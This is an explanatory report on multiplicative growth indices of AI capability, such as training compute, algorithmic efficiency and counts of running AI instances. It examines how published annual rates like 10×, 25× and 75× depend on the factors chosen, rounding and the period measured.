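# Multiplicative growth models of AI capability and how their fitted rates depend on baseline and period

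## Growth rates and the quantities being multiplied

Multiplicative growth models of AI capability multiply several growing quantities and report the growth of the product as one annual rate. The quantities are usually the number of AI systems that the available hardware can run, the computation used to train them, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Forecasters use the result to estimate how quickly the combined work of AI systems could grow, and sometimes when it might rival the work of human researchers. Below, *product index* refers to the product, and *factor* refers to each quantity being multiplied.

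*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the "AI population", the number of AI systems running at a fixed level of ability, could grow about 25× a year. It multiplies a 2.5× yearly growth in the computing power available for running models by a 10× yearly improvement in how efficiently models run. The paper bases the 10× partly on two other trends, growth of about 4.5× a year in the computation used for the largest training runs and improvement of about 3× a year in training algorithms. A further 3×, for improvements that developers make after the main training, would raise the total from 25× to 75×. Each of these rates depends on the dates and models chosen for the comparison, so the product does too.

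### The quantities in plain terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares the largest training runs with a high-end graphics card for home computers, which can perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year at full speed. The most compute-intensive model of early 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would take one such card about 45,000 years. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases supply many of the figures in this field, estimates that the later model Grok 4 used ten times as much.

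Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model, measured in operations per second or per day, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 10²⁵ FLOP of inference a day. At that rate, five days of inference would use as many operations as training the largest model of early 2025 (own arithmetic). People often write just "compute" for either quantity, so Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, warns readers that "compute" in his model of AI research means inference compute, whereas most of the literature uses it to mean training compute.

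Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, relative to an earlier method. It is like fuel economy in cars, where driving the same distance on a third of the petrol is a threefold gain. The standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match its performance has since fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year for gains in algorithmic efficiency in general. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*, the compute the earlier method would have needed for the same result.

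An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances of the same model can run at once, up to a limit set by inference compute. The maximum number is the total inference compute divided by the amount one instance uses. Inference compute therefore usually enters a product index through the number of instances.

That count is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI was about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The count also depends on which model the hardware runs. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Growth rates are less sensitive than levels to errors that stay the same from year to year. If the estimates for this year and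 next year are both ten times too high, dividing the second by the first cancels the error.

### From a product to a sum

The general form of a product index with three factors is

*I*(*t*) = *N*(*t*) × *C*(*t*) × *A*(*t*)

where *N* is the number of instances, *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *t* is time in years. Not every published index has these three factors, but the algebra is the same for any list. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

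ln *I*(*t*) = ln *N*(*t*) + ln *C*(*t*) + ln *A*(*t*)

The *log growth rate* of a quantity, written *g*, is the yearly increase in its natural logarithm. Since the logarithms add, so do their increases:

*g*(*I*) = *g*(*N*) + *g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)

The *growth factor* *G* is the number by which the quantity multiplies in one year, and *G* = e^*g*. Multiplying growth factors is therefore equivalent to adding log growth rates.

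Genewein and colleagues use a different set of factors. They multiply 1.5× a year for hardware improvement, 2.5× for growth in investment and 3× for algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25× a year for effective compute. In logarithms (own arithmetic), the sum is 0.405 + 0.916 + 1.099 = 2.420, so algorithmic efficiency supplies 45% of the growth and hardware improvement only 17%. They then round 11.25× down to 10× as a conservative estimate. This adjustment is small over one year, but it compounds, lowering the final figure by a factor of 3.2 over the ten years for which they extrapolate.

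The same rule lets us find a missing factor by division. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× while the raw computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6×. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.8× (own arithmetic), which is the combined growth from everything that made each unit of raw computing power more productive.

The growth rate of a product index doesn't depend on the units of its factors. Measuring *C* in trillions of FLOP instead of single FLOP subtracts the same constant from ln *I* on every date, so the growth rate doesn't change. Forecasters seldom state the level of the index because instances multiplied by FLOP is not a quantity anyone can picture.

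### Four ways to state one rate

Sources state growth in at least four ways, and moving between them needs only the growth factor *G*:

- log growth rate per year: *g* = ln *G*
- doubling time in months: 12 ln 2 / ln *G*
- orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year: log₁₀ *G*
- percentage growth per year: 100 × (*G* − 1)

The table applies the first three to the rates in the 25× example (own arithmetic).

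| Growth factor per year | Log growth rate | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year | Quantity in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.92 | 9.1 | 0.40 | Inference compute |
| 3× | 1.10 | 7.6 | 0.48 | Algorithmic efficiency in training |
| 4.5× | 1.50 | 5.5 | 0.65 | Training compute |
| 10× | 2.30 | 3.6 | 1.00 | Efficiency of running models |
| 25× | 3.22 | 2.6 | 1.40 | AI population |

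The log growth rates for 2.5× and 10× add up to the one for 25×, and so do the orders of magnitude. With doubling times, the reciprocals add instead, so multiplying a quantity that doubles every 9.1 months by one that doubles every 3.6 months gives a product that doubles every 2.6 months.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, lets readers switch between units. It shows training compute for frontier language models growing 5× a year, doubling every 5.2 months, or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Economists tend to prefer log growth rates. Tadepalli cites figures showing that OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 "log points" a year (about 2.3×) and that AI laboratories' headcount grew by roughly 140% a year (2.4×). Percentages are the easiest form to misread, since 140% growth multiplies a quantity by 2.4, not 1.4.

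Percentage growth rates are also poor units for comparing a fast process with a slow one. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour, and a forum post, *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, repeats the figure for the number of AI models that can run. If AI grows 25× a year and human research grows 5% a year, the annual growth rates are 2,400% and 5%, a ratio of 480, which is close to the published figure. But over a single month the same two trends give 31% and 0.41%, a ratio of about 76, and over two years the ratio is about 6,000 (own arithmetic). Only the length of the period has changed. The ratio of the log growth rates is 66 whatever the period, which is still enormous but well below 500. The ratio of the doubling times, 14.2 years against 2.6 months, is also 66.

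### What "exponential" asserts

A quantity grows exponentially when its log growth rate is constant, so that it multiplies by the same number in every year of the period. This differs from the everyday use of "exponential" to mean very fast. A savings account at 2% interest grows slowly but exponentially. If a quantity grew 6× last year and 2.5× this year, its growth was fast but not exponential, because the multiplier changed.

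The formula for exponential growth is *X*(*t*) = *X*(0) × e^(*gt*). Taking logarithms gives ln *X*(*t*) = ln *X*(0) + *gt*, a straight line whose slope is the growth rate *g*. This is why forecasters plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. On the data site *Old/New*, for example, Dror Poleg plots the largest training run to date on an axis where each step up is a tenfold increase. If the points fall on a straight line, the growth rate is constant. If the line bends upwards, the growth rate is rising, and if it flattens, the rate is falling.

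Growth rates in real data change over time. Our World in Data finds that training compute doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010 and roughly every six months since, a change from about 1.4× to 4× a year. On a logarithmic chart, the two periods form straight segments with different slopes, and a single line through all the points would describe neither. More recently, Epoch AI's figures show that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew at roughly 6× a year in 2023 and has grown at about 2.5× a year since 2024.

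A logarithmic axis also hides errors that would be obvious on a linear one. If the axis covers ten orders of magnitude, a value half of what the trend predicts sits only 3% of the chart's height below the line. Several kinds of curve look straight on a logarithmic axis for a while. An S-shaped curve, for example, is nearly exponential before it starts to level off. A straight line is therefore evidence of a constant rate during the years in the chart, but much weaker evidence of one in later years.

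Small differences in annual growth rate compound into large differences over several years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, which corresponds to doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Five more years at 5× would multiply training compute by about 3,100, while 4× would give about 1,000 and 6× about 7,800 (own arithmetic).

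### Inputs and measured performance

All the factors so far describe what goes into AI systems or how many of them can run. A product index built from these factors may predict capability rather well, but measuring capability requires giving systems tasks and recording how they do.

This literature often uses two measures of performance. A model's *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Tadepalli reports that the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days since 2023, or 3.6× and 6.9× a year (own arithmetic). The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI systems) into one number. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September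 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These two measures track the same models over overlapping years, but one grows by multiplication and the other by addition. A rise of 14 points a year has no constant growth factor to compare with 25×. Whether progress in performance looks exponential therefore depends partly on the scale a test's designers chose. How inputs affect performance is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues allow that exponential growth in effective compute could produce linear growth in frontier capabilities, exponential growth, or something in between.

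Some authors connect inputs to outputs with an explicit assumption. MacAskill and Moorhouse define "AI research effort" as the number of human researchers who would make an equivalent contribution, which is a measure of output. They then assume that this effort rises in line with the number of AI researchers running, and note that there is room for disagreement. This assumption lets them use 25× a year, the growth rate of an input, as the growth rate of an output.

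Performance on a test can also differ from performance on the job. Bengio and colleagues point out that a model that gets 90% on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. Inputs and performance are not entirely separate either. Researchers can count chips without testing any model, but they can only estimate algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and measuring how much compute each method needs to reach it. Algorithmic efficiency, one of the three factors in the general formula, therefore already includes a performance measurement, along with any faults in the test.

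## How the indices are built

### An index from 2020

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give an early example of a product index. They multiplied two estimates of change between 2012 and 2018. The first, which Hernandez had published earlier with Dario Amodei, is that the computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000. The second is that the computation needed to train an image classifier as good as AlexNet fell by a factor of 25. Hernandez and Brown call the product, 7.5 million, the increase in effective compute available to the largest AI experiments.

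The efficiency data ran a year longer than the compute data. By 2019 a newer model, EfficientNet, had raised the efficiency gain to 44×, but the paper used the 2018 figure of 25× so that both factors covered the same years. With 44×, the product of the two factors would have been 13.2 million (own arithmetic).

Hernandez and Brown define the effective compute of a 2018 training run as the compute researchers would need to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up the models of 2012. The researchers may add compute, the extra parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and data that go with it, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody tried this, and on these figures it would have needed 25 times the compute of the largest training run of 2018. Hernandez and Brown also considered a definition based on what an elite team from 2012 could have done with a large amount of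 compute, but they dropped it because nobody could observe the answer.

The two factors describe different systems: the 300,000× applies to the largest training runs, such as the game-playing systems AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, while the 25× comes from small image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown call this part of their work "more speculative than the rest of the paper". On balance, they think 25× is too low. They found a 61× saving in machine translation over three years and an 8× saving in Go over one. Their method also measures progress only after a capability exists, so it leaves out the progress that produced AlexNet, and they argue that such breakthroughs could be worth 100× or more. But they concede that some efficiency gains apply to only one domain, and that they don't know how typical image recognition is.

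They give no annual rate. If 2012 to 2018 counts as six years, the product grew about 14× a year, with compute growing 8.2× and efficiency 1.7×. If it counts as five, the product grew about 24× a year (own arithmetic). On a log scale, compute accounts for 80% of the growth and efficiency for 20%.

### From training runs to a population of AI systems

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the same two factors but go on to estimate how many AI systems could run.

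MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 4.5× a year for training compute is the midpoint of the 4–5× range that Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends as a summary of growth from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch AI found growth of 4.1× a year for notable models (those that meet its criteria of citations, performance, historical importance or use) and 5.3× for the ten largest models at any time. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that many estimates for the largest recent training runs are informal, and that the 90% interval for 2022–2024 alone runs from 1.5× to 11.8×.

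The rate used for algorithmic efficiency is 3× a year, from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also gives a later estimate of 2.5× a year for frontier models and 1.5× for small ones.

Multiplying 4.5 by 3 gives 13.5, which MacAskill and Moorhouse report as "over 10×" and then treat as 10×. Up to this point, their index is the same kind as Hernandez and Brown's and describes how much better the largest training runs are getting.

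The next step accounts for how better training reduces the hardware needed to run each copy of a model. If developers can train a better model, they can also train a smaller one that matches last year's. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate this gain at about 10× a year too, and give two arguments for the figure.

One is the fall in prices. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). When *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* came out in March 2025, a model that scored better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost about $0.04 per million tokens, a 500-fold drop. That is 7.9× a year if spread over three years, or about 15× a year over the 2.3 years between the two dates (own arithmetic), so "around 10×" is a fair summary of the price data.

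Prices are an imperfect measure of efficiency. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates of 5× to 13× a year for the fall in price, but a conservative 3× a year for the gain in algorithmic efficiency when running openly available models. Competition and cheaper hardware help to explain the gap. Cheaper hardware also helps companies afford more inference compute, so multiplying the fall in price by the growth in inference compute counts some of the hardware gain twice.

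The other argument, which is theoretical, is that doubling effective training compute "very roughly" halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss mixed evidence for this in a footnote. In experiments with a simple board game, ten times more training compute reduced the compute needed at run time by a factor of about 15, which is slightly better than one for one. For language models, however, they derive a weaker link. Training compute depends on a model's size multiplied by the amount of data, while the compute needed to run the model depends on size alone. If a better method lets developers halve both the size and the data, training takes a quarter of the compute, but running the model takes half. On that reasoning, a 10× gain in effective training compute makes models √10, or about 3.2×, cheaper to run (own arithmetic). This is close to the 3× that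 Genewein and colleagues cite, so the 10× depends heavily on the price data.

The remaining factor is inference compute, at 2.5× a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach it by two routes:

- The total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3× a year since 2019. If the split between training and running models stays the same, inference compute grows at that rate too.
- The revenue of major AI companies grows 2–3× a year, and each dollar buys about 1.35× more computation every year. Using the low end for revenue, they get 2.7×. The high end would give about 4× (own arithmetic).

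Multiplying 2.5 by 10 gives 25× a year for the "AI population". This means that if AI companies used all of a year's growth in inference compute and efficiency to run more copies of models with unchanged abilities, they could run 25 times as many. To apply the same rate to AI *research effort*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that the share of inference compute devoted to research stays constant.

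Without the intermediate rounding, the product is 4.5 × 3 × 2.5 = 33.75, or about 34× a year (own arithmetic). This is consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's "at least 25×", but the difference between 34× and 25× compounds to a factor of about 20 over ten years.

They also think 25× is probably too low because developers can use better training to make each copy smarter instead of running more copies, and smarter copies may be worth more. One of their examples is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of four world-class players who suggested moves and tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on them. The example supports their point about ability, but it also suggests that 25 times as many copies of the same model may do much less than 25 times as much useful research.

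### The extra factor of 3

The post-training enhancements that raise 25× to 75× include giving a model tools and teaching it to reason step by step before answering. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this 3× factor from the AI company Anthropic. Without rounding, the full product would be about 101× (own arithmetic).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable, includes a product index. Anthropic multiplied annual growth of 4.2× in training compute, 2.8× in algorithmic efficiency and 3× in post-training enhancements to get about 35× a year for 2018–2024. It used this index to set the policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, defined as two years of average progress in a single year. Two years of growth at 35× a year is 1,225×, so Anthropic set the threshold at roughly 1,000× in one year.

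Anthropic described the 3× as an informal estimate. Elsewhere in the same policy, it wrote that it had no metric for the effect of post-training improvements, so it used six months of calendar time instead to decide when staff should test a model again. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the 3× "purported". It triples the result of their calculation, although it is clearly the weakest number they use.

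MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many post-training enhancements work by making better use of more inference compute. A model that gives better answers by reasoning for longer uses more hardware per task, which leaves less for other copies. Counting the full 3× as growth in the AI population may therefore overstate that growth.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) adds orders of magnitude instead of multiplying growth factors. He estimates that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Together they make one order of magnitude, or 10×, a year. The compute rate comes from Epoch AI's data. The efficiency rate comes from studies of image recognition over 2012–2021 and language models over 2012–2023. He warns that the error bars for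 language models are wider because leading laboratories no longer publish their methods.

The essay applies this count to the four years between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Aschenbrenner estimates that physical compute grew 3,000× to 10,000× and that algorithms added one to two orders of magnitude, for a total of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. This averages 13× to 32× a year (this report's arithmetic), faster than his trend of 10× a year. He explains that GPT-2 was a small experiment compared with the hardware already available, so the jump to GPT-3 was unusually easy.

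MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same comparison and get a 10⁵- to 10⁶-fold increase, or 18× to 32× a year (own arithmetic). Both calculations cite Epoch AI for GPT-2's training compute, but Aschenbrenner uses about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, while MacAskill and Moorhouse use 1.9 × 10²¹. The lower starting value roughly doubles the total growth to any given endpoint.

Aschenbrenner expects another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, or 100,000×. He calls this a four-year period, over which one order of magnitude a year would give only 4. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 4.8 years before the end of 2027. A 100,000-fold increase is 18× a year over four years and 11× a year over 4.8 (own arithmetic), so much of the apparent acceleration comes from counting the period as four years.

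Aschenbrenner treats post-training improvements differently from Anthropic. He calls them "unhobbling" and considers them roughly as important as compute or algorithms. He estimates some of them in effective compute, such as a gain of more than 10× on mathematics and reasoning problems when a model works step by step. But he finds it hard to put them on the same scale as the other two factors, so he describes them separately and leaves them out of the total. He uses the total as a rough, qualitative guide to how capable the next models will be, and he expects a jump in ability about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

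### One rate for all the hardware

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper, combines such factors into one growth rate of effective compute, citing Aschenbrenner for the idea. It multiplies 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10×.

Genewein and colleagues take the 1.5× for hardware from six decades of improvement in computation per dollar. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that this rate still holds, at 1.49× a year for AI chips since 2023. The 2.5× for investment covers only the last decade. Multiplying the two gives 3.75× a year for physical compute, close to the 4× Genewein and colleagues report for the largest training runs. Epoch AI's 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020 is higher, partly because developers have been training for longer, which adds compute to a run without new hardware.

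For the 3× for algorithms, Genewein and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown among their sources, but efficiency in that study doubled every 16 months, which is only 1.7× a year (own arithmetic). Later work on image recognition and language models supports 3×, and they mention a more recent estimate of about 6×. Using 6× instead of 3× would raise the product to 22.5× (own arithmetic). They say that 10× is at the lower end of published estimates and that the true rate could be much higher or lower.

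The quantity that grows is the effective size of all the hardware in use. Genewein and colleagues compare having better algorithms to owning a larger fleet of computers. At 10× a year, the effective fleet would be 10 billion times larger after ten years. They write that for every AI system we can run today, we could then run more systems than there are people.

They also calculate a narrower index for the cost of having AI do a fixed task. It leaves out investment, since spending more money doesn't make a task cheaper. Multiplying annual gains of 1.5× in hardware and 3× in running efficiency gives 4.5×, and the index uses "at least 4×". At 4× a year, a task that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

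### Why 10×, 25× and 75× answer different questions

The table shows which factors each construction includes. Figures are per year unless it gives a period.

| Construction | Physical compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Post-training gains | Separate factor for inference compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 300,000× (2012–2018) | 25× (2012–2018) | No | No | 7.5 million× (2012–2018) |
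| Aschenbrenner | 0.5 orders of magnitude | 0.5 orders of magnitude | Described, not added | No | 10× |
| Anthropic | 4.2× | 2.8× | 3× | No | 35× |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, effective training compute | 4.5× | 3× | No | No | Over 10× |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, AI population | 4.5×, converted into cheaper running | 3×, converted into cheaper running | No | 2.5× | 25× |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, with post-training gains | As above | As above | 3× | 2.5× | 75× |
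| Genewein and colleagues | 1.5× hardware, 2.5× investment | 3× | No | No | 10× |

None of the indices has a separate factor for data, although the *International AI Safety Report* lists data as a third driver of progress and puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5× a year. A larger dataset takes more operations to process, so training compute already reflects it.

A made-up example helps distinguish the 10× from the 25×. Suppose a company's largest training run this year uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and its hardware can run one million copies of the resulting model. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rates, next year's largest run will use 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms will make that run as effective as one using 1.35 × 10²⁷ FLOP with this year's methods. The company will also have 2.5 times as much hardware for running models.

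The company can use this progress in two ways. It can keep the model's ability fixed and reduce the hardware each copy needs, which lets it run about 25 million copies. Or it can train a better model that needs as much hardware per copy as the old one, and run 2.5 million copies of that. The 10× measures how much the company's training has improved, however it uses the improvement. The 25× applies only if all of the improvement goes into running more copies. The company can also mix the two, but it can't run 25 million copies that each have the full gain in ability.

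The 10× from Genewein and colleagues is the same number but another different quantity. They apply it to the number of systems that could run, so 25× is the closer comparison. Their rate is lower because they count physical compute only once, as growth in the total stock of hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse count it twice, because larger training runs produce models that need less compute to run, and more hardware then runs them. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a larger training run can produce a small model that needs little compute. But the result then depends on how much less compute the models need, and with the √10 from their footnote, the 25× would become 7.9× (own arithmetic).

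The 75× is meant as a growth rate for what MacAskill and Moorhouse call AI research effort, so it covers how well each system works as well as how many there are. Tadepalli's model of AI research separates *efficiency*, which is how much research a unit of inference compute produces on tasks that AI can already do, from *capability*, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. More copies of an unchanged model add nothing to capability, so in his terms the 25× combines growth in efficiency with growth in hardware. Post-training enhancements can improve efficiency or capability, and a single factor of 3 can't distinguish the two. For example, a model that learns to use a web browser may do its old tasks faster or take on tasks that no number of earlier copies could have finished.

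## What counts as one more system

The number of AI systems is the most loosely defined factor in a product index. It can mean the distinct models developers have trained, the models above some compute threshold, the instances that available hardware could run, or the agents people are actually running. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.) These counts have changed at very different rates, and one has recently fallen.

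### Distinct models

The simplest method is to count the models released in a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses Epoch AI's database of notable models as of February 2026 and counts 119 models for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025. The growth factor is 0.97× for the last year, or 0.89× a year over the two years (own arithmetic). Including this factor in a product index would lower the index's growth.

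Over a longer period the count has risen. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) finds that the number of notable models has grown 12% a year since 2010, or 18% among those whose training compute is known. A constant percentage rate may not be the right description, though, because a straight line that adds three or four models each year fits the 2010–2024 data slightly better than an exponential does.

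The recent fall may be partly an artefact of delays. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database, and a model can't become highly cited until other researchers have had time to cite it. In one of its scenarios, Epoch AI assumes that these delays account for all of a slight decline since 2021.

The total also depends on what makes two models distinct. Epoch AI's projections count only new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further, count as one model. Under this rule, Epoch AI counted 70 notable models for 2023 and Stanford HAI counted 119, though later additions to the database probably explain some of the gap. The direction of the trend also changes if models don't have to be notable to be counted. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, have tripled since 2023.

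### Models above a threshold

A second count includes only models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Governments have an interest in this count because some laws, including the EU's AI Act, use compute thresholds to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and about 235 by the start of 2030 (range 61 to 528), depending mainly on investment and on how many developers can afford the largest runs. The central figures imply growth of 2.0× a year (own arithmetic).

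Very little of that growth comes from developers training more models. In the central scenario, the number of notable models released each year grows by 18% a year. The number with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run grows by only 11% a year, reaching 11 in 2030. But the compute of the largest run grows 4.6× a year, so ordinary models can soon reach a threshold that only the biggest model could reach in 2025.

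Suppose developers release 20 models every year. The second largest always uses half as much compute as the largest, the third a quarter, and so on. The largest run grows 4× a year and just reaches the threshold in the first year. One model qualifies that year, followed by three, five and seven in the next three years. The running total goes 1, 4, 9, 16, even though developers release the same number of models each year. The total's annual growth factor also keeps falling, from 4× to 2.25× to about 1.8×, so the rate a forecaster reports depends on how long ago the largest run reached the threshold.

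Epoch AI's projection has the same shape. Its total triples from about 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later, and then roughly doubles each year. A running total can't fall, even in a year when developers release fewer models.

Another problem with old thresholds is that small models seldom qualify as notable. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2025, but only 156 were notable.

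### Instances that the hardware could run

Forecasts of an "AI population" use this count. With *F* for total inference compute and *c* for the inference compute that one instance uses, it is

*N* = *F* / *c*

and the log growth rates are

*g*(*N*) = *g*(*F*) − *g*(*c*)

The number can therefore rise because there is more hardware or because each instance needs less of it. Growth in installed chips is a separate subject, but *c* is at least as problematic.

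Li and Bye define an agent as one continuously running session. They estimate how many chips manufacturers can make from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, and multiply by the number of sessions each chip can run. A session that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs. Their range of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees therefore equals about 33 million to 170 million sessions (own arithmetic). If the same chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could support about 1.9 billion sessions. A forecaster who changed the reference model from one year to the next could therefore raise the count more than tenfold even if the number of chips stayed the same.

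The length of the work matters as much as the model in determining how many users the same chips can serve. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model, on requests of 8,000 tokens. On requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of agents, they could produce 500 million. Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second, so the chips could serve up to 570 million users at once in the first case and 14 million in the second (own arithmetic). Output falls mainly because the chips have to store everything the model has read so far and go back to it for each new token. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, reports that long conversations fill the fast memory and force operators to move some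 of the stored text to slower memory.

Instances also share hardware, so *c* depends on how many of them are running together. To produce one token, the chips must load the model's parameters from memory, and one load can serve every user in a batch. For a rack of 72 chips serving *B* users with the shorter requests, Epoch AI calculates, before correcting for real-world losses, that

- arithmetic takes 1.5*B* milliseconds
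- moving data takes 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds

The two happen at the same time, so the slower one determines the total time. With 100 users, moving the data takes 919 milliseconds, or 9.2 milliseconds per user. With 869 users, the two times are equal, and the time per user is 1.5 milliseconds (own arithmetic). Each instance on a full rack uses about a sixth of the hardware time it would use on a nearly empty one.

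Holding the model and the length of requests fixed removes most of these problems. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that world inference capacity grows 3.4× a year. This matches the growth in the chips' total arithmetic speed, which sets the limit in the long run because the chips' total speed at moving data grows faster, at 4.1× a year.

A newer estimate, published in November 2026, gives more weight to memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and their connections to other chips as well as by operations per second. Li combined the index with chip sales data to get the 4.6× growth in capacity for running agents mentioned earlier. The 2.6× figure beside it is the growth in the chips' capacity for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format often used to run models. Since the index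 compares chips, the gap between the two figures should come mostly from better memory and connections, and not much from more efficient models. The estimate covers a single year, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

All of these estimates count sessions or tokens, but the hardware needed to complete a task can follow a different trend. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for model quality, the price of a token fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025–2026, so a dollar bought about 2.1 times as many tokens each year (own arithmetic). But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased tokens per task faster than tokens got cheaper. If prices follow compute, the number of tasks the world's hardware could complete grew no faster than the hardware itself. By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse inferred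 from earlier prices that running efficiency grew 10× a year.

### Agents at work

Hardware capacity limits how many instances can run at once. The number actually running at any moment is harder to find, and most evidence about it is indirect.

One proxy is the number of tokens companies process. Epoch AI cites Google's figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second and an outside estimate of about 5 billion a second for all providers. Both have been growing roughly 10× a year. Use can grow faster than capacity for a while, because some hardware is idle and much of the traffic goes to models smaller than Kimi K2.6. But if use were a tenth of capacity today, and the two kept growing at 10× and 3.4× a year, use would reach capacity in about two years (own arithmetic). After that, the number of agents at work could grow only as fast as hardware and efficiency allowed.

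Token use is also an unreliable measure of the number of agents. Zhu finds that the same task takes more tokens than it did a year ago, so token use can rise without any increase in agents or finished work.

Spending is another proxy, and it can give much more extreme rates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* include an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. At that rate, it would grow about 4,100× in a year (own arithmetic). This growth was observed over only a few months at one company, so it doesn't belong in an annual index.

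### What each count does to the product

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, effective training compute grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5× a year. The table combines each count with this compute in an index. The products are this report's own calculations.

| Count of systems | Growth per year | Product with 13.5× | What the product describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released | 0.97× (2024–2025) | 13× | Roughly, total effective compute used in training |
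| Notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.0× (projected, 2027–2030) | 27× | Nothing clear, because the growth of the largest run enters twice |
| Possible instances, fixed model | 3.4× | 46× | Number of copies and quality of training, mixed |
| Possible agents, by Li's estimate | 4.6× (one year) | 62× | The same mixture |
| Tokens processed, as a proxy for agents at work | About 10× | 135× | Actual use and quality of training, mixed |

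Under the first count, multiplying the number of models trained by the average training compute per model gives total training compute. This measures how much training the field does, whether or not anyone runs the models. The 4.5× figure describes the largest runs, not the average run. In Epoch AI's central scenario, the number of models near the largest run grows 11% a year and the largest run grows 4.6× a year, so the total compute of those models would grow about 5.1× a year (own arithmetic).

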